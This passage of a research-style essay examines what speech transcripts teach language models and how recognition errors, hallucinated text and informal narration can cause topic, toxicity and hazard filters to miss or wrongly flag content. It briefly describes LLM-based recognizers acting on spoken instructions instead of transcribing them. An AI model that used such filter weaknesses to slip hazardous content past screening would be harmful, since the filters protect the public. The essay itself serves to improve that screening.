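| "Get the old glue off, right down to bare wood, or the new stuff won't hold." | Clean the joint and understand why | Know which tool to use, because the woodworker picks up a chisel without naming it |
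| "Now a bit of this on here, and some in there." | Guess that glue goes on both parts | Know the type or amount of glue |
| "Push it home and snug this up till you get a little bead all the way round." | Recognize when the joint is tight enough | Know that "this" is a clamp, or where it goes |
| "If the leg starts to twist, back it off and go again." | Correct a common fault | Judge how much twist is too much |
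| Stands the chair on a flat table, in silence, to check that all four feet touch | Nothing | Know that this step exists |
| "Wipe that off and leave it overnight." | Wait long enough before using the chair | Be sure what to wipe off |

An experienced woodworker could do the repair from this text, but a beginner would probably get stuck at the clamp. Readers can tell from vague words that something is missing. However, the transcript contains no hint of the check on the flat table, and someone who skips it may glue the chair so that it rocks.

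A language model is more like the experienced woodworker, because it has also trained on written guides to furniture repair. It can learn about clamps from those guides and about twisting legs from the video. A transcript can therefore add to what a model knows even if nobody could follow the transcript on its own.

### Models trained on recognized speech

The most direct way to find out what transcripts teach is to train models with and without them. In an early large experiment, *ASR-Generated Text for Language Model Pre-training Applied to Speech Tasks* (2022), Pelloin, Dary and colleagues transcribed 350,000 hours of French television and radio into 3.5 billion words (19 gigabytes) of lower-case text without punctuation. Their speech recognizer had a word error rate of 9% to 12% on test recordings.

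The researchers used the text to train several versions of FlauBERT, a French model with 137 million parameters originally trained on 71 gigabytes of mostly written text. One version continued training from the original model, one was trained on a mixture of speech and writing, and two were trained on transcripts alone. The table compares the original with the best of the new versions on each task.

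| Task | Original model | Best version trained on transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting hotel-booking calls (error rate, lower is better) | 12.4% | 12.0% |
| Sorting news items by topic (F1 score after ten rounds of training) | 0.809 | 0.824 |
| Analyzing the grammar of speech (accuracy) | 85.6% | 87.7% |

The gains are small, and the one on booking calls is within the margin of error. Much of the gain in grammar may have come from adapting to text without punctuation. When Pelloin and colleagues added a full stop to the end of each utterance, the original model's accuracy rose to 87.5%, almost as high as the best version's.

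Rare words were a weakness because the recognizer could write only the 160,000 words in its vocabulary. On words outside that vocabulary, grammar accuracy fell by 14.0 points for a model trained only on transcripts and by 11.5 points for the original model. Technical instruction uses many rare words, so this weakness could matter for practical knowledge, although Whisper has no fixed word list because it builds words from smaller tokens. The experiment is still useful evidence that a model can learn from recognized speech, but the recordings were mostly news, and none of the three tasks tested whether a model had learned how to do anything.

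*The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment, with a model that translates an Amazonian language into Portuguese. Trained on written sources, the model scored only 23 out of 100 on conversation for similarity to reference translations. The developers then added 3,408 sentence pairs, 1,156 of them from speech. Scores on speech rose by 23.7 to 27.0 points, while scores on written text changed by less than one. A little speech can evidently teach a model to handle speech, though some of the gain may have come from the other new pairs. Translation tests whether a model can handle spoken style, not whether it learns practical knowledge.

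Instructions seem to be good training material. *Register Always Matters* (2025) compared models that were each trained on a different register of text, such as lyrics, opinion or how-to instructions. The how-to model was among the best, although a model trained on the full mixture of registers did better. This doesn't establish that spoken instructions are as good as written ones.

Kandpal and colleagues gave the transcripts in the Common Pile a low weight, apparently without testing them separately. The low weight is weak evidence against speech as training text, because they also used PubMed medical papers and Project Gutenberg books only once, and they repeated parliamentary debates, which are a record of speech, six times.

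Kandpal and colleagues did test removing a different source, a collection of exercises such as question answering. They trained one model with 1.7 billion parameters on their full mixture and another without the exercises. Without them, the average score on seven benchmarks fell from 40.8 to 40.0, and the score on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, fell from 39.9 to 37.6. The exercises made up 0.51% of the mixture, close to the transcripts' 0.47%. A source this small can apparently change scores noticeably, at least when it resembles the tests, though some of the change could be chance.

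The same experiment would work for transcripts, but the published results don't include it. The most informative benchmark would probably be PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of the physical world. The model trained on the full mixture scored 65.8 on it, while a model trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, scored 73.4. If narration teaches practical skills, adding more transcripts to the mixture should narrow that gap.

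### Poor copies or practical detail

Arguably, transcripts are mostly poor copies of written manuals. In Xu and colleagues' videos, fewer than a quarter of the sentences described a step, and a quarter of the details in those steps were pronouns or missing. Written instructions are also far more plentiful, so another account of a familiar task with the quantities missing adds very little.

One argument for training on transcripts is that they may supply practical detail that manuals leave out. *Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video* (2023) compares narration with written steps from wikiHow and describes the steps as very generic and often inconsistent with what the person in the video does. Someone who talks while working is more likely to mention a fault that has just appeared or how to tell when to stop.

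Learners seem to value such remarks. *Substantial, Decomposable, and Invisible* (2026) describes a user study in which participants compared ordinary instructional videos with videos that showed a situation closer to their own. In the matched videos, a synthetic voice read out only the instructions. Participants chose the matched videos four times out of five for speed and quality of work, but were split over which were better for learning. Interviews suggested that they were split because the ordinary narration explained more, for example that a tourniquet can go over clothing. The study did not measure learning, and a good manual could include the same explanation.

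Which view is right probably depends on the task. Bakers have written down nearly everything about a basic loaf, but the only explanation of how to repair an unusual chair may be in one experienced repairer's video. Averaging over all transcripts could therefore make them look redundant even if a small share contain knowledge found nowhere else in the corpus.

Researchers could measure how much transcripts add to the written part of the corpus by listing specific details from a random sample of transcripts, such as the bead of glue around the joint, and searching the written text for each one. If they found nearly all of the details there, the transcripts would mostly repeat the written text. Finding many details only in transcripts would support the view that narration adds information, though it wouldn't show that a model learns it.

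To test what a model learns from narration, researchers could train three otherwise identical models: one with added transcripts, one with the same amount of written instruction on the same tasks, and one with the same amount of unrelated text. They would then test all three on details that appear only in the videos. If the model trained on transcripts did no better than the others, the details would be too rare or too garbled for it to learn. Researchers could then train a fourth model on transcripts that people had corrected, to measure how much of the loss came from recognition errors and how much from the missing picture.

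The value of a transcript also depends on what else is in the corpus. A transcript that covers the same material as a manual, but less well, adds little if the manual is also there. If a hazard filter removes the manual but misses the transcript, the transcript may become the model's best source on the subject.

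## Tests of what speech recognizers get wrong

Whether a filter catches a faulty transcript depends partly on which words the speech recognizer got wrong. Recognizers make more errors on online video than on most benchmark recordings, and they tend to do worse on names and specialist terms than on everyday words. They also sometimes write words that nobody said.

### Error rates on online video

YTSEG is a set of 19,299 English YouTube videos that includes lectures, podcasts and news. In *Reading Between the Waves*, Freisinger, Seeberger and colleagues (2026) transcribed YTSEG's test videos with several recognizers. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 19.6% on these videos, compared with 11.2% on the long recordings of the Open ASR Leaderboard.

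Some of the extra errors probably come from the reference transcripts. Freisinger and colleagues used the transcripts released with the videos as the correct text, and people who write captions tend to tidy up speech. Suppose a baker says "so you wanna, um, let it rest" and the caption reads "let it rest". If a recognizer writes every spoken word correctly, four of its words count as errors against a three-word reference, for an error rate of 133%. The smallest Whisper model, which has 39 million parameters to large-v3's 1,550 million, had an error rate of 24.9% on the same videos. If most of the errors were real mistakes by the models, the gap between the two would probably be wider.

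*Beyond Word Error Rate* gives some idea of how much a measured error rate depends on the reference transcript. The researchers scored dictated messages against both the script the speaker was reading and a record of what the speaker actually said. In a quiet room, systems that write speech word for word had error rates 2.2 to 4.0 points lower against the record than against the script. Script and speech differed by only about 4% of words, and many captions probably differ from the speech by more.

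Speech recognizers' error rates vary widely across technical lectures. *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates* (2023) compared Whisper with YouTube's captions on lectures from NPTEL, an Indian program of online university courses. Whisper had a word error rate under 20% on 84.0% of the videos, and YouTube did on 75.6%. Both systems tended to do badly on the same lectures, so retranscribing a difficult lecture with a different recognizer may not help much.

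The best recognizers of 2026 are more accurate than Whisper, but the system that leads on short clips doesn't necessarily lead on long ones. In Srivastav and colleagues' figures for March, Cohere Labs Transcribe came first on short clips but got 9.7% of words wrong on long recordings, compared with 7.3% for the best system. Those recordings are earnings calls, TED talks and interviews, not lessons filmed in a kitchen or workshop. A reasonable guess is that a good current recognizer gets 5% to 10% of words wrong on clear narration. Corpora built from older captions or an early version of Whisper probably contain more errors.

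### Substitutions, deletions and insertions

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* tested CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper, on conversations recorded in a quiet room with thirteen young British men who had regional accents. Three linguists checked the transcripts and found 1,341 errors, which affected about 10% of the text.

| Type of error | Share of errors | Words affected | Example |
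|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 59% | 49% content words, 41% function words | "brakes" became "breaks" |
| Deletion | 37% | 24% content words, 56% function words | "York" would simply vanish from "I live in York" (invented example) |
| Insertion | 4% | 79% function words | "for long time" became "for a long time" |

Content words here are nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, names and numbers, which indicate most of a document's subject. Function words, such as "the" and "of", are ones a topic filter can mostly ignore. Multiplying the shares in the table shows that about 38% of the errors replaced or dropped content words. At an overall error rate of 10%, that is roughly four content words lost per hundred words spoken.

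About 5% of substitutions sounded exactly like the original, and another 64% shared some of its sounds. The linguists judged that 88.5% of substitutions changed the meaning, and that about a quarter of all substitutions changed it but still made sense and sounded right. A person checking the transcript or software that looks for garbled sentences could easily miss those.

Deletions are even harder to detect, because nothing in the text shows that words are missing. In one case the recognizer skipped eleven seconds of speech, about fifty words, which in a cooking video could be the whole list of ingredients.

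A transcription error can mislead a reader without affecting a filter that selects text by topic. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) points out that writing "hyperthyroidism" for "hypothyroidism" could be dangerous for a patient, while writing "a" for "the" hardly matters. But a filter for medical text would work equally well with either thyroid condition, and would have trouble only if the recognizer replaced the term with words from outside medicine.

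### Why rare terms become common phrases

A recognizer looks for the words that are most probable given the sound. Bayes' rule divides that probability into two parts:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right is how well the words fit the sound, and the second is how likely the words are regardless of the sound. Whisper doesn't calculate them separately, but both affect its transcript.

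A speech recognizer can write the wrong word even when the audio fits the right one better, because it also weighs how likely each word is in the sentence. Suppose a baker says "make the poolish tonight", meaning a wet mixture of flour, water and yeast that ferments before the baker adds it to the dough. To use invented numbers, if the sound fits "poolish" five times better than "polish", but the recognizer has learned that "polish" is a hundred times more likely in such a sentence, it will favor "polish" by 20 to 1. If the baker has been talking about flour and yeast, the odds shift toward "poolish", provided the recognizer has learned the word.

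The linguists found real examples of this tendency. "Gurmukhi", the script used for writing Punjabi, became "good monkey", and "Eccleshill", a place in Bradford, became "a cool little". The tendency has exceptions. In an earlier study by one of the linguists, a recognizer turned "a bit of dessert" into "a bit of Giza".

A recognizer can get a word right one time and wrong another. CrisperWhisper got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13, but "Gurdwara", a Sikh place of worship, only 1 time out of 3.

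Developers can reduce these errors by training on specialist vocabulary. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's team collected terms from fields such as finance, medicine and software and created training data that contained them. Accuracy on such terms improved, most for software, though other changes to the system may have contributed. Subjects with less commercial demand for transcription, such as traditional woodworking, may benefit less.

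### Specialist terms, names and numbers

*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) compared error rates on all words with those on a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. One test set, from the company Eka Care, has accented English with many drug names. The other consists of mock consultations with a doctor.

| Recognizer | Eka, all words | Eka, medical terms | Consultations, all words | Consultations, medical terms |
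|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base.en | 23.0% | 30.8% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| Moonshine base | 22.3% | 30.6% | 20.2% | 25.2% |
| MedASR | 17.9% | 18.6% | 42.8% | 24.5% |

The two general-purpose recognizers, Whisper and Moonshine, did 4 to 8 points worse on medical terms than on words overall. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because Behling counts a name of several words as one unit. If a recognizer writes "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine", the whole term counts as wrong, even though "insulin" is right. Both models are small, and larger ones would probably make fewer errors in every column.

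MedASR, a recognizer trained on doctors' dictation, got more than twice as many words wrong in the consultations as either of the other two recognizers, but it did about as well on medical terms. A filter for medical subjects might therefore work about equally well on all three sets of transcripts, although MedASR's are far harder to read.

In the dictation test, all eleven systems also got names right less often than other words. Whisper, for example, got 88.0% of names right and 94.5% of other words. But the test had only 183 name words, and after correction for the number of comparisons, only one system's gap (9.7 points) was clearly larger than chance would explain. *OSynth* (2026) found a similar pattern in meeting transcripts, where names, numbers and technical terms made up about two thirds of the mismatches it extracted. Giving the recognizer a list of the workplace's jargon helped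 with names and terms but helped less with numbers.

Recognizers often get a number right but write it in an unexpected form. In the dictation test, Qwen3-ASR wrote 68% of numerals as words, such as "seven" for "7". Units vary too, and Behling's scoring counts "500 milligrams" as an error if the reference has "500 mg". A filter that looks for quantities would need to recognize all these forms.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) found that Whisper medium transcribed dates well but place and product names poorly in recordings of Wikipedia articles. It also garbled the punctuation in some figures, producing strings such as "$1.2.211", and had trouble with long numbers that were split between two segments of audio. Recipes mostly use short numbers, so the problem with long numbers probably matters more for technical subjects.

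### Accents and background noise

To isolate the effect of accent, *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (Bao, 2026) used synthetic voices to read the same questions in four accents and transcribed the recordings with Whisper large-v3. On one set of questions, the error rate was 9.4% for the American voice, 10.6% for the Filipino, 11.0% for the Indian and 14.5% for the Nigerian. The American voice also had the lowest rate and the Nigerian the highest on two other sets. Each accent had only one voice, so the exact gaps may not be typical of speakers from those countries.

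Bao then gave the transcribed questions to systems that search for documents and answer from them. On one benchmark, when a system answered the written question correctly but failed on the transcribed one, mistranscribed names were involved 87% to 96% of the time. This is a test of search, but it shows that a few mistranscribed words can account for most of the practical harm.

Noise can raise error rates much more than accent does. The dictation researchers also tested audiobook sentences replayed in a room and recorded from a distance. The sound of several people talking raised error rates in these tests to between 38.7% and 94.9%, and most of the errors were missing words. When a speaker dictated with a fan running nearby, no system's error rate exceeded 12%. Noise from a stand mixer or a table saw might have an effect anywhere between these two, and narrators often stop the machine before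 they speak or record the narration afterwards.

### Text that nobody spoke

Recognizers can also invent text, which researchers call hallucination. The risk is greatest when nobody is speaking, such as when a woodworker sands a board without talking or music plays while a cook kneads dough. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* tested several Whisper models on audio without speech, where the correct transcript is empty. The table gives the share of clips for which each model produced words.

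| Audio | Clips | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 | Large-v3 turbo | Turbo retrained on Malay speech and non-speech audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room noise | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 9.3% |

These rates are high partly because the test left out Whisper's usual fallback of transcribing doubtful passages again. Other tests measured how often large-v3 invented text for non-speech clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3%, while *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) gives rates between 63% and 95%, depending on the collection of sounds. The tests also differ in what they count as invented text. Changing Whisper's settings offers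 only limited help, according to *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025).

Invented content is much rarer in transcripts of ordinary speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper* reports that Koenecke and colleagues found it in about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions in 2024, with a higher rate for recordings with long pauses.

How a developer cuts the audio matters a great deal to the transcript's accuracy. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports endless repetition, or words where a voice detector found no speech, in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips with a lot of background sound. The rate was only 0.41% in a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos already cut to speech. A pipeline that transcribes whole soundtracks will take in audio like AudioSet's, though most tutorials contain more speech.

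Much of the invented text consists of stock phrases, such as "Thank you for watching". GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us* describes an extreme case involving a 2011 Ethiopian television broadcast in Amharic. Whisper large-v1 filled the last several minutes of the transcript with requests to subscribe to a channel, and large-v3 added similar sign-offs. Whisper can barely transcribe Amharic, so this case is not typical of English. Still, a model would learn these phrases from YouTube videos whose captions continue over the closing music.

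Invented stock phrases are mostly clutter and would rarely affect a hazard filter, but other invented text could. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check 3,611 short clips of earnings calls, chosen to be difficult because seven recognizers disagreed about them. The recognizers had invented text in 21% to 44% of these clips. On average, ten short phrases such as "okay" and "thank you" accounted for 55% of the inventions, but for most of the recognizers, a language model judged that more than a quarter of the inventions severely changed the meaning. Many inventions were short and fluent, so a test for improbable text did poorly at finding them.

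### What newer systems have changed

One remedy is to train recognizers on audio without speech so that they learn to output no text for it. This helped the Malay version of Whisper in the table, but it also made that model miss more real speech. When people said the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, the Malay model recovered only 41.1% of them, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports better results from training on both silence and spoken versions of the same phrases. The best model output words on 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still output words 47.8% of the time on real recordings without speech.

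Another remedy is to run a voice detector first and discard any audio it classifies as silence. In the dictation test, one popular detector, Silero, stopped Whisper from producing text for silent clips, but it also discarded quiet speech, raising Whisper's error rate on whispered messages from 10.1% to 51.4%. With another detector, TEN, the rate rose only to 10.7%, so the choice of detector can matter more than the choice of recognizer when a speaker is hard to hear.

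Some newer recognizers use a full language model as their decoder, which introduces new kinds of failure. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unintended translation, unsupported repetition, the loss of large stretches of speech, and "instruction execution", in which the recognizer acts on what the speaker says instead of transcribing it. Instructional narration is full of commands. A recognizer couldn't carry out most of them, such as "fold the dough", but it might act on "make a list of your ingredients".

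### Unsafe words in children's videos

Recognizers can also make harmless speech look unsafe. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, examined about 7,000 videos from 24 YouTube channels for children. They compared YouTube's own captions with transcripts from Amazon's recognizer and searched both for 16 words that are plainly unsuitable for children. Nearly one in ten videos had at least one of these words in one of the transcripts.

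Two people then listened to the audio for a random sample of 100 passages containing five of the words. The speakers had not said the words in any of the passages. Typical errors turned "crab" or "craft" into "crap". Likely causes included background music, songs, young children's speech and speakers for whom English was a second language. Amazon's system often assigned these words high confidence, so discarding low-confidence words would not have removed all the errors.

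Of the two systems, Amazon's produced more than nine tenths of the unsuitable words in the channel-by-channel counts. Both have probably changed since 2022, so the rate of one in ten is weak evidence about current recognizers, but the errors have the same cause as the change of "poolish" to "polish". Swear words are common in adult speech and writing, and a recognizer trained on adult language may assign them a higher probability than the word spoken in a children's video.

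Ramesh and colleagues also tried to repair the errors by using language models to choose among similar words. The best model restored the right word on its first attempt in only 25% to 28% of cases. One model, BERT, assigned "porn" a higher probability than "corn" after "I love".

These errors cause more false positives in filters. For example, the toxicity classifiers that Kandpal and colleagues ran on the Common Pile's transcripts could have removed some harmless videos because of words that nobody said. A recognizer could also mistakenly output a term from a hazard blocklist, but this is probably much rarer because most of those terms are technical and recognizers tend not to output rare words.

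### Average error rates and the words a filter needs

Medical terms made up only 2.7% of the words in Behling's consultations. Suppose two recognizers each get 100 words wrong in a 1,000-word consultation with 27 medical terms. One gets every medical term right, and the other gets all 27 wrong along with 73 everyday words. Both have an error rate of 10%, but a blocklist of medical terms would easily flag the first transcript and match nothing in the second.

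Speech recognizers rank differently depending on which words are scored. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tested 19 systems on items that are useful only if every character is right, such as web addresses, commands and file paths. The system with the lowest word error rate came twelfth at recovering these items. Across all 19, the rank correlation between word error rate and exact recovery was −0.28, where −1 would mean that a system with a lower error rate always recovered more items. Web addresses are harder to transcribe than most technical terms, so the correlation may well be stronger for ordinary vocabulary.

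*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (Li, 2025) found that transcription errors in emotional speech follow systematic patterns linked to particular types of word. The tests of names and medical terms also suggest that errors depend on the type of word. Random errors would matter less, because a filter could rely on other words nearby. None of these tests used the terms on a hazard filter's list, so how often recognizers transcribe those terms correctly can only be inferred from results for other specialist vocabulary.

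Repeating a term makes it more likely to be transcribed correctly at least once, but how much more depends on the term. If a term has a 75% chance of being transcribed correctly each time, like "Bradford", and a speaker uses it four times, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.25^4, or 0.4%, assuming the errors are independent. For a term with a one-in-three chance, like "Gurdwara", it is (2/3)^4, or about 20%. The real risk is probably higher, because the speaker, accent and recognizer are the same each time, and a recognizer that has never learned a word will keep getting it wrong.

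## Experiments on classifiers given transcripts

Speech recognition errors affect a filter's output only when they change which documents it flags, and several research groups have measured how often that happens. Most of them studied classifiers of toxicity, topic or speaker intent, not of knowledge useful for weapons, so their results can only suggest how a hazard filter would behave. Errors have little effect when a long conversation contains many clues to the right label, but they can have a large effect when the label depends on a few words. Informal wording can also mislead a classifier, even when the transcript is accurate.

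### Adding errors to correct transcripts

In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) tested how many transcription errors a language model can tolerate by varying the errors while keeping the content the same. They had a synthetic voice read correct transcripts of meetings, court cases and interviews, added echo and progressively louder office noise, and transcribed the recordings with a small version of Whisper. Including the correct text, this produced seven sets of transcripts, with word error rates from zero to about 90%. Four language models performed three tasks on each set: summarizing meetings, answering questions about conversations, and labeling the purpose of single utterances, such as asking a question or making a statement.

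The summaries did not get significantly worse until about 20% of the words were wrong, though this point ranged from 7% to 30%. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of about 20% on the YouTube videos in YTSEG, so many transcripts of online video are probably near that point. Of the three tasks, labeling utterances is the most like filtering but the least informative. The models did it badly even with correct transcripts, so transcription errors could not lower their scores much.

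The researchers then repaired one kind of word at a time, copying the right words from the correct transcript. They rated each repair by how much it improved the task for the number of errors it removed:

effectiveness = relative gain in task score ÷ √(reduction in word error rate)

These are the averages for GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models:

| Words repaired | Summaries | Answers to questions |
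|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.499 | 0.311 |
| All content words | 0.479 | 0.202 |
| Nouns | 0.305 | 0.211 |
| Function words | 0.181 | 0.133 |
| Verbs | 0.073 | 0.090 |
| Adverbs | −0.023 | 0.071 |

Names and nouns mattered most, and verbs mattered surprisingly little. If the same is true of filters, a recognizer does more damage by losing "sourdough" than by losing "fold". The result for questions may partly reflect the test, since the answers were short phrases from the conversation and many were probably names. These repairs required the correct transcript, which a corpus developer doesn't have, so they only show how much a perfect repair would help.

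Freisinger and colleagues used real YouTube videos. Their models had to find the sentences at which a YTSEG video moves to a new topic. One model used only text, while the other also used two seconds of sound on each side of every sentence break. With the transcripts released with the videos, the text-only model had an F1 score of 48.8 and the other 53.0. Both did worse on automatic transcripts:

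| Recognizer | Word error rate | F1 points lost, text only | F1 points lost, text and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.6% | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Whisper tiny | 24.9% | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Vosk small | 38.1% | 12.8 | 5.8 |

At the highest error rate, the text-only model lost about a quarter of its score and the model with audio lost about a ninth. In the videos where audio helped most, the researchers often found a pause, a drop in pitch or a burst of music between topics. Such sounds mark a change of topic but don't identify the new one, so they would not protect a hazard filter in the same way. They could still help indirectly if used to divide a long transcript into sections that a filter can judge separately.

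### A few clues or many

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) ran the test closest to hazard filtering. They started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues and replaced one turn at a time with something unsafe, such as harassment, deception or a threat of violence, at five levels of severity, producing 24,000 spoken dialogues. Language models then gave each dialogue a safety score from 0 to 1. For each level of severity, they subtracted the average score of the unsafe dialogues from that of the safe ones, and used the smallest of the five differences as the model's sensitivity.

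Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a sensitivity of 0.457 with the correct text. Its sensitivity fell to 0.282 with transcripts from Whisper's large model, even though Whisper got only 1.95% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe attribute the drop to how few words in a dialogue reveal the problem, so that losing one or two can hide it.

This may not be the whole explanation. Whisper's base model got 5.27% of the words wrong, more than twice as many, yet Llama's sensitivity with the base model's transcripts was 0.288. If lost words caused the whole fall, the less accurate recognizer should have lowered sensitivity more. Something both sets of transcripts shared, such as punctuation or how they divided the turns, may also have lowered the scores. The effect also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score when given text alone fell from 0.08 to 0.015, while the score of a smaller model,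 MiniCPM-o, rose from −0.127 to 0.226.

If safe and unsafe scores only move closer together, a developer can restore much of the recall by setting a separate threshold for transcripts, but no threshold will help if the revealing words are gone. Llama still put 92.4% of pairs of severity levels in the right order with the large model's transcripts, compared with 94.1% with the correct text, which suggests that the scores moving closer together was at least part of the problem.

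Other classifiers have worked on transcripts with far more errors. In *Toward Automated Detection of Biased Social Signals*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to predict whether doctors and patients showed above-average warmth, attentiveness and similar qualities during three-minute stretches of a visit. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

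| Transcript | Word error rate | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Reference | 0.737 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 43.3% | 0.763 |
| Whisper large | 55.4% | 0.798 |

The classifier did no worse on automatic transcripts than on human ones, and it scored highest on the transcripts with the most errors. This doesn't show that errors help, because the data came from only 91 visits, several qualities had very few positive examples, and scores varied between qualities by much more than the differences in the table. The reported error rates are probably too high, because identifying details had been removed from the human transcripts. For the same reason, Whisper's transcripts may have contained speech that the human ones lacked. Still, the result is fair evidence that a classifier can work despite many transcription errors.

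Other tasks give similar results. Li found that emotion classifiers lost little accuracy when transcripts had fairly low error rates, and sometimes did better on Whisper's transcripts than on correct ones. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) gave the same language models transcripts from a good speech recognizer and from a much worse one. On tasks that depend on words rather than tone of voice, the models' answers from the two sets of transcripts agreed almost completely (0.93 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

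The likeliest reason for the difference is redundancy. A warm doctor is warm throughout the visit, so dozens of phrases point to the same label, but Ivry and Watanabe's dialogues had only one unsafe turn. Suppose a filter flags any transcript with at least three mentions of bread terms, and the recognizer gets each mention right 75% of the time, independently of the others. For a transcript with n mentions, the chance of a flag is:

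P(flag) = Σ (from k = 3 to n) C(n, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(n − k)

| Mentions in the speech | Chance that the filter flags the transcript |
|---|---|
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 6 | 96% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% |

With perfect transcription, the filter would flag all four. How well a filter tolerates transcription errors depends on the number of relevant mentions, not the document's length. An hour-long vlog that spends two minutes on bread may contain only three or four mentions. Recognizers also tend to repeat their mistakes, so repeated mentions help less than the table suggests.

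### Why missing words can be worse than wrong ones

Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2019), in *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, compared types of error by adding them artificially. Their classifier detected Alzheimer's disease from the way people described a picture. When they deleted 40% of the words at random, its F1 score fell by more than 10%. Replacing 40% of the words with common words that sounded similar lowered it by 6.3%, and inserting the same number of extra words lowered it by 2.8%.

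Deletions did the most harm because the classifier relied heavily on sentence structure, and a missing verb can remove most of that structure while a wrong word leaves most of it intact. This explanation applies only weakly to a topic filter. If a baker says "poolish", the filter loses that clue whether the recognizer writes "polish" or omits the word.

Deletions could still be worse for a topic filter, for two other reasons. Real recognizers often drop several words in a row, and one lost eleven seconds of speech in the British conversations described earlier. A gap that long can remove every mention of a term, even if the speaker repeats it. Deletions also give a correction program nothing to work from, whereas a wrong word usually preserves some of the sound of the right one.

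### Mistakes on perfect transcripts

Better speech recognition can't fix mistakes that a classifier still makes when every word of the transcript is correct. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) tested toxicity classifiers for such mistakes, using 1,954 short clips of English and Spanish speech. Whisper's transcripts were inaccurate for 21% of the clips, so the researchers corrected them and reran three text-based classifiers: a word list, a classifier trained on online comments, and one trained on both speech and text.

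The corrections raised the F1 scores slightly. The word list and the classifier trained on both speech and text were more likely to flag a harmless clip if it mentioned a social group, such as women or a religious group. The classifier trained on online comments did not have this bias. Correcting the transcripts hardly changed how often any of the three wrongly flagged such clips. The researchers concluded that improving the classifiers would reduce this bias more than improving transcription. Their result is weaker evidence about transcripts with many errors, because 79% of the transcripts they tested were already correct. The labels are also uncertain, because annotators initially agreed unanimously about toxicity in only 66% of clips.

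A hazard filter could make the same kind of mistake by treating a mention of a dangerous subject as instruction. For instance, it might flag a history lecture, and a better transcript would not prevent the error.

Informal wording more often makes a filter miss something it should catch. Rahbar, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Topic Matching in the Wild*, tested software that detects topics, such as refund requests, in customer-service calls. The speech recognizer had a word error rate of 14.3%, and about a quarter of the customers' utterances contained a filler such as "uh" or "you know". The researchers compared lists of 3,658 key phrases for 173 topics with language models given either the same phrases or a one-sentence description of the topic.

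| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| List of key phrases | 85.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the key phrases | 83.9% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given a description | 86.6% | 82.9% |

The keyword list missed more than a third of the relevant utterances. Transcription errors alone can't explain this, because the language model found many of the missed utterances in the same faulty transcripts. Customers evidently asked for things in words that weren't on the list. A list with "refund", "money back" and "reimburse" would miss someone who says "I want back what I paid you". However, a language model can also infer what a garbled phrase meant, and without correct transcripts, Rahbar and colleagues couldn't separate this ability from its ability to recognize paraphrases.

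Missing punctuation alone can make transcripts harder for a model to analyse. Pelloin and colleagues found that adding a full stop after each utterance improved the grammatical analysis of French speech. They used human transcripts of meetings, interviews and family dinners, so the improvement had nothing to do with speech recognition errors. The model had learned from written text and had come to rely on punctuation.

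Classifiers can also struggle with nonstandard speech. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) compared topic and intent classifiers on standard German and German dialects. Text classifiers did best on standard German, while classifiers that worked directly from audio tended to do better on dialect. But text classifiers did better on dialect when given transcripts from a very good speech recognizer than when given exact ones, probably because the recognizer's output was closer to the standard German the classifiers were trained on. A filter may therefore work better on a less literal transcript, although the researchers warn that the recognizer can also produce nonsense.

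### How narration hides its subject

A recipe might describe one step in making bread as "Shape the sourdough into a ball, place it in a floured proofing basket and refrigerate overnight." A baker on video might describe the same step as "So I just tuck this under, like that, pop him in here, and, oh, my sister rang last time I was doing this, anyway, in the fridge till tomorrow."

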